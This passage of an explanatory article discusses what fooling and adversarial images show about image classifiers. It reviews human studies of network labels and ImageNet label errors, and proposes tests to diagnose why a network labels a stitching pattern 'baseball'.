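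One experiment on the dimpled-manifold model can meet all three requirements. Researchers could generate 32 × 32 colour images from 20 adjustable numbers, so that they know the manifold exactly. About 20/3,072, or 0.65%, of a random change's squared length lies along such a manifold, so they could test their measurement by checking whether it gives this figure for random changes. The model predicts a smaller share for adversarial changes that fool a trained network. The researchers could then train new networks with starting weights that are smaller in the directions off the manifold. If steep slopes in those directions develop because they make training easier, they should return. If they are left over from the random starting weights, the new networks' slopes should stay small, and the boundary should lie farther from the images.

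## What does a misclassification show about what a network has learned?

One of the fooling images from 2014 shows red stitching on white, and AlexNet labelled it a baseball. The label might mean only that the classifier had to choose a class. It might also mean that the network has learned an incorrect concept of a baseball, or even that it detects a ball where there is none. The label fits all three explanations, so researchers need other evidence to decide between them.

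### Four claims about one label

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond the label |
|---|---|
| "Baseball" had the highest score among the listed classes | None |
| The network detected patterns typical of baseballs | The score falls when someone removes those patterns, and the patterns are more common in photographs of baseballs than in others |
| The network's notion of a baseball includes such images | The network computes much the same features for them as for photographs of baseballs, and keeps the label when it could decline |
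| The network sees a baseball | The network can also locate the ball, count several balls and tell a ball from a drawing or a pattern |

High confidence adds less than one might expect. If class k has softmax confidence p, then

z_k − log(sum over j ≠ k of exp(z_j)) = log(p / (1 − p)).

For a confidence of 99.99%, the right side is about 9.2, so the logit for "baseball" is at least 9.2 higher than any other. But that logit could be 12 or −38, because subtracting 50 from every logit leaves all the probabilities the same. So the image may match "baseball" well, or it may match "baseball" poorly and every other class even worse.

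Even a high logit doesn't show that the network detected stitching. The dotted images made for OpenCLIP contained only scattered specks on white, yet they scored higher than real photographs of their classes.

The claim about the network's notion of a baseball is ambiguous. If that notion is the set of images that the network labels "baseball", the claim is the same as the first one in the table. A stronger reading is that the network processes the pattern much as it processes photographs of baseballs. The label alone doesn't show this, since a person who has to call an orange-yellow blob either a bagel or a pinwheel will probably choose "bagel" without thinking that such blobs are bagels.

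Saying that someone sees a baseball usually implies that they believe a ball is there. An ImageNet classifier has no output for "this looks like a baseball but isn't one", so its labels alone cannot show that it believes this. Researchers would have to test the classifier on other tasks to find out.

A correct label alone doesn't show that a network has learned what an object looks like. BagNet, for example, often correctly labelled photographs of a tench, a type of fish, because of the angler's fingers.

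### People given the same choice

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people a choice similar to the network's. They told most participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels. In the first experiment, people saw 48 patterned images from 2014 and chose between AlexNet's label for each one and a random label from another image. A second group chose between AlexNet's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob. Two more groups chose from all 48 labels, and one of them was asked "What is this?" instead of what a machine had said.

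Other experiments used evolved static, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures. Each had about 200 participants, except the last, which had 400. The table gives the share of people who did better than guessing, which Zhou and Firestone emphasised. It also gives the average share of images on which people matched the network, which Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated from the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

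| Images and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, one of eight images for a given label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
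| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels to choose from, people matched the network almost five times as often as they would have by guessing, but they still disagreed with it on about 90% of the images. None of the 335 people in those two experiments matched it on as many as half of the images.

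The share of people above chance is also high partly because of how Zhou and Firestone counted. With 48 labels, they included everyone with at least two matches and half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated how many blindfolded people would pass this test:

P(two or more matches) + ½ × P(exactly one match) ≈ 0.264 + ½ × 0.372 = 0.45.

The result of 88% is well above 45%, so the agreement is real, but it is much weaker than the percentage suggests.

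Agreement also varied greatly between images. One image that the network labelled "chainlink fence" looks like one, but agreement on 21 of the 48 images was no better than chance. The network's label was among people's five most frequent answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% expected by chance, but it was the most frequent answer for only about a quarter.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were ruling out labels that obviously didn't fit. They showed people ten of the patterned images, each with the network's label and three alternatives. When the alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. The researchers also tried alternatives that suited the image, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for a bright orange curve that the network labelled "volcano". With these, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from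 guessing.

The researchers chose these alternatives by eye, so labels that fit the images even better could have lowered agreement further. The network could also choose those labels, but it was more than 99% confident in its own. The features that let the network pick one class out of 1,000 only let people narrow the choice to several.

An image that many networks label the same way does not necessarily make more sense to people. Dujmović and colleagues found 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way with high confidence. When the alternative labels suited the image, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance. Another test used images of static that a gradient method had generated for AlexNet and ResNet-18. People did no better than chance at picking which of three images matched a class.

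Human agreement with a network's labels is evidence that some fooling images contain patterns typical of their class. It doesn't show that the network relied on the patterns people noticed, or that people would have recognised anything without the list of labels. Zhou and Firestone doubt that most participants recognised the objects. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be a real dog. Neither the networks nor the participants could express this distinction in their answers.

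Experiments could let people say when they can't tell what an image shows. The interface released with *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* has a "Cannot tell" button beside the ten class labels, because a lucky guess would otherwise count as recognition. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) points out that predicting a network's label also differs from being fooled oneself. It says that no known visual illusion meets the definition of an adversarial example, since small changes to almost any image can fool a network.

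Other research finds more overlap between people and networks when photographs are changed slightly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that changes made to mislead networks also affect people. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), people who saw only the change identified the photograph's original class from 20 options far more often than chance. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that common attacks sometimes produce images that people also put in a different class. The original label then no longer fits the image, so an answer counted as the network's error may be reasonable.

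### Mistakes on ordinary photographs

The correct label is often in doubt for unaltered photographs too. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision transformer made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. Earlier researchers had listed several acceptable labels for many of these photographs. Five reviewers examined the mistakes and discussed any disagreements about new ones. The network had labelled one yellow car a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same model and style of number plate.

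Reviewers judged that 298 of the 676 answers were correct or unclear, or that the original label was wrong. The other 378 fell into four groups.

| Kind of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes | 64.0% | A wall clock labelled "sundial" |
| Choosing the nearest class for an object that isn't on the list | 14.3% | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" |
| Choosing a class that fits the surroundings | 13.8% | A desk with a screen and mouse, but no computer in view, labelled "desktop computer" |
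| Missing an unusual example of a class | 7.9% | A stove labelled "hamper" |

The reviewers rated 41% of the 378 as major, meaning that someone who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. That is about 23% of the apparent mistakes they started with. They also collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four leading networks made major mistakes. Another network available in 2022, which they had not used to choose the photographs, labelled 42 of them correctly.

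Vasudevan and colleagues searched the training images for the causes of some major mistakes. The network had labelled an upright hammer outdoors as a shovel, and the ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. For a picture the network had wrongly labelled "dishwasher", eight of the ten most similar images showed cluttered dishes and no dishwasher. If those eight were labelled "dishwasher", the network had learned to apply the label as it was applied in training. However, the team measured similarity with features from before the network's final training on ImageNet, so the comparison suggests that the classifier used the surroundings but does not confirm it.

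Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) automated the sorting of errors in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* and applied it to 962 networks. Their program first discards errors caused by overlapping classes or missing labels, then assigns each remaining error the least severe explanation that fits, if there is one. For more accurate networks, the program left a smaller share of errors unexplained.

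The program did not explain 62 of the 378 mistakes above. For the other 316, its category matched the human panel's 73% of the time. The panel attributed 52 mistakes to the surroundings, the category that matters most for what a network has learned, but the program assigned only seven of these to that category. It uses the category when the predicted class often appears in photographs with a class that is present in the image. This makes the surroundings a plausible cause, but testing whether they changed the label would require removing or replacing them.

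The 2022 and 2024 reviews concentrated on answers that counted as wrong. Networks can also agree with a wrong label, and these errors stay hidden unless someone checks every image. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel ImageNet's whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes an earlier part of the project, which covered a selection of 625 classes and found that about 40% of the images had several valid labels and about 5% contained no object from any ImageNet class.

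One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" actually shows a sidewinder, a similar American snake. The team traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Scoring against the old labels counts "sidewinder" as an error and "Saharan horned viper" as correct.

With the new labels, the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet rose by at most 1.2 percentage points, while that of large multimodal chat models rose by 5 to 6. One likely reason is that the ImageNet-trained networks have learned some of the original labellers' habits, including their mistakes. However, the annotators who made the new labels were not experts on most species, and they could see suggestions from other models, which may have influenced them.

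Label errors are especially common among images that networks appear to misclassify. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 images have wrong labels. A network disagrees with 50 of those labels and makes 50 real mistakes on the other 940 images. The wrong labels affect 6% of the images but account for half of the network's 100 apparent mistakes.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports such an effect in its audit of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that a set of networks failed to classify. The audit covered the images that come from ImageNet's validation set. In an earlier relabelling project, human raters had accepted none of the proposed classes for 39% of these images, compared with 6% of the validation set as a whole. For images without detailed human labels, the audit used two AI models as judges, but these models missed many wrong labels when the audit tested them. Until people have checked its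 labels, a collection of hard images is therefore poor evidence of what networks have failed to learn.

### Could some errors come from real but misleading patterns?

After ruling out label errors, researchers can ask what the network responded to. Those who study adversarial examples have often treated the patterns behind them either as noise or as real properties of photographs that people overlook. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that some may instead be artefacts, meaning systematic patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world, such as lens flare in a photograph.

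His main example comes from signal processing. A signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1 can be approximated by adding up waves:

S(x) = (4/π) × (sin x + sin(3x)/3 + sin(5x)/5 + …).

With any large but finite number of waves, the sum overshoots to about 1.18 next to each jump. Adding more waves doesn't remove this peak but moves it closer to the jump. The peak isn't the signal's true value, but someone who knows what causes it can use it to find the jump.

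A network's features might work in a similar way. For example, averaging over positions gives repeated stitching a high score, which helps identify baseballs in ordinary photographs but is misleading elsewhere. If so, an error doesn't necessarily show either that the network has learned only noise or that it has found something in baseballs that people miss.

Buckner proposed tracing such patterns to particular choices in a network's design. Engineers had already traced checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images to a setting in the layers that enlarge the image. He also suggested comparing networks with different designs and settings, since a pattern that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact.

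One reply draws on the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a second network learned to classify ordinary photographs from adversarial changes alone. If the first network's processing had created the patterns, they should have been of no use on unaltered photographs. Eric Wallace objected that the training labels came from the first network, so they could have passed on what the first had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but answered that only non-robust patterns could have carried that information. The patterns could still be artefacts, because two networks of similar design may distort photographs in similar ways, just as two cameras with similar lenses produce similar flare.

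Other researchers in the published discussion of that experiment saw no need for a special explanation. They argued that networks rely on superficial correlations in their training data, which fail when the images change, and that adversarial examples are the worst case of this. The main concern is then whether a correlation still holds where people use the network. Buckner partly agrees, noting that the same overshoot can be an error for one purpose and useful for another.

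The accounts can still lead to different predictions. If an error comes from averaging, it should be rarer in networks that combine positions differently, even when they learn from the same photographs. If it comes from a correlation in the photographs, changing the photographs should have more effect than changing the network's design.

### Diagnosing the baseball

Suppose a network labels the stitching image "baseball" with 99% confidence. The list of classes may contain no better label, or the stitching alone may be enough evidence for "baseball". The network may compute nearly the same features for the image as for photographs of baseballs. Or the search that produced the image may have found a peculiarity of this one network. Several of these explanations can be true at once, so each needs its own test.

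Researchers could train a version of the network with a "none of these" class. A confidence threshold would not reject the stitching image, because the network's confidence is already 99%. The examples for the new class should not come from the program that made the stitching image, or the network may learn to detect that program's style, as the retrained AlexNet partly did. The new network must also still recognise photographs of baseballs, since a network that puts too many images in the new class would reject the stitching image for the wrong reason. Retraining changes the features as well as the available classes, so the result would be only indirect evidence about the original network.

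Researchers can test whether the stitching matters by painting over the red lines, but this leaves a nearly blank image, which could itself change the label. They should therefore also make the stitches green, scramble their arrangement, and alter an equally large area elsewhere. They should measure logits, because confidence can barely change even when the logits change a lot. With only one serious rival class, a fall in the logit lead from 14 to 7 lowers confidence only from 99.9999% to 99.9%. Hiding the stitches in photographs of real baseballs would show whether they are necessary for the baseball label or only sufficient.

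Researchers can measure how far the stitching image's features lie from those of the training baseballs, and check whether that distance is greater than for any of ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of baseballs. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) uses a related measure, the distance to a class's convex hull, which is the smallest convex set that contains all the class's training points. On CIFAR-10, choosing the class with the nearest hull was 94.40% accurate, compared with 94.37% for the usual method. But a hull also contains the empty space between training points, so an image can lie inside it without being close to any of them.

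**Researchers should also test the image on networks that took no part in the search**, including copies trained from new starting weights, networks with different designs and networks trained on other photographs. With 1,000 classes, the chance of a network agreeing by accident is 0.1% only if all labels are equally likely. If the networks label 5% of all red-and-white patterns "baseball", one agreement among 20 networks is no more than we would expect for any such pattern. Researchers can also repeat the search to see whether stitching appears again.

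| Test | Result | What one can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Option to decline | The network declines | The forced choice probably contributed to the label |
| Option to decline | It still answers "baseball" | The lack of an alternative is not enough to explain the label |
| Stitching removed | The logit falls far more than in the controls | The network uses stitching as evidence for "baseball" |
| Stitching removed | The logit hardly changes | Something else in the image produces the label |
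| Features compared | They lie among those of baseball photographs | The network does not distinguish the image from baseballs at that layer |
| Features compared | They lie well outside | The class region extends beyond the training images |
| Other networks | Most also answer "baseball" | The cause is something the networks share, such as similar training photographs |
| Other networks | Few do | The label depends mainly on details of this network |

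Suppose that the "baseball" logit drops sharply when the stitches turn green, most other networks agree on the label, the features lie well outside the range for baseball photographs, and the retrained network declines the label. Researchers could then say that red stitching is strong evidence for "baseball" in many networks trained on such photographs, and that it can be enough for the label without a ball. They could not justifiably say that the network represents the pattern as it represents a baseball. That claim would have good support if the features matched those of baseball photographs in several layers and the retrained network kept the label. Even then, the tests would not show that the network sees a ball, because its only task in them is to choose a label.
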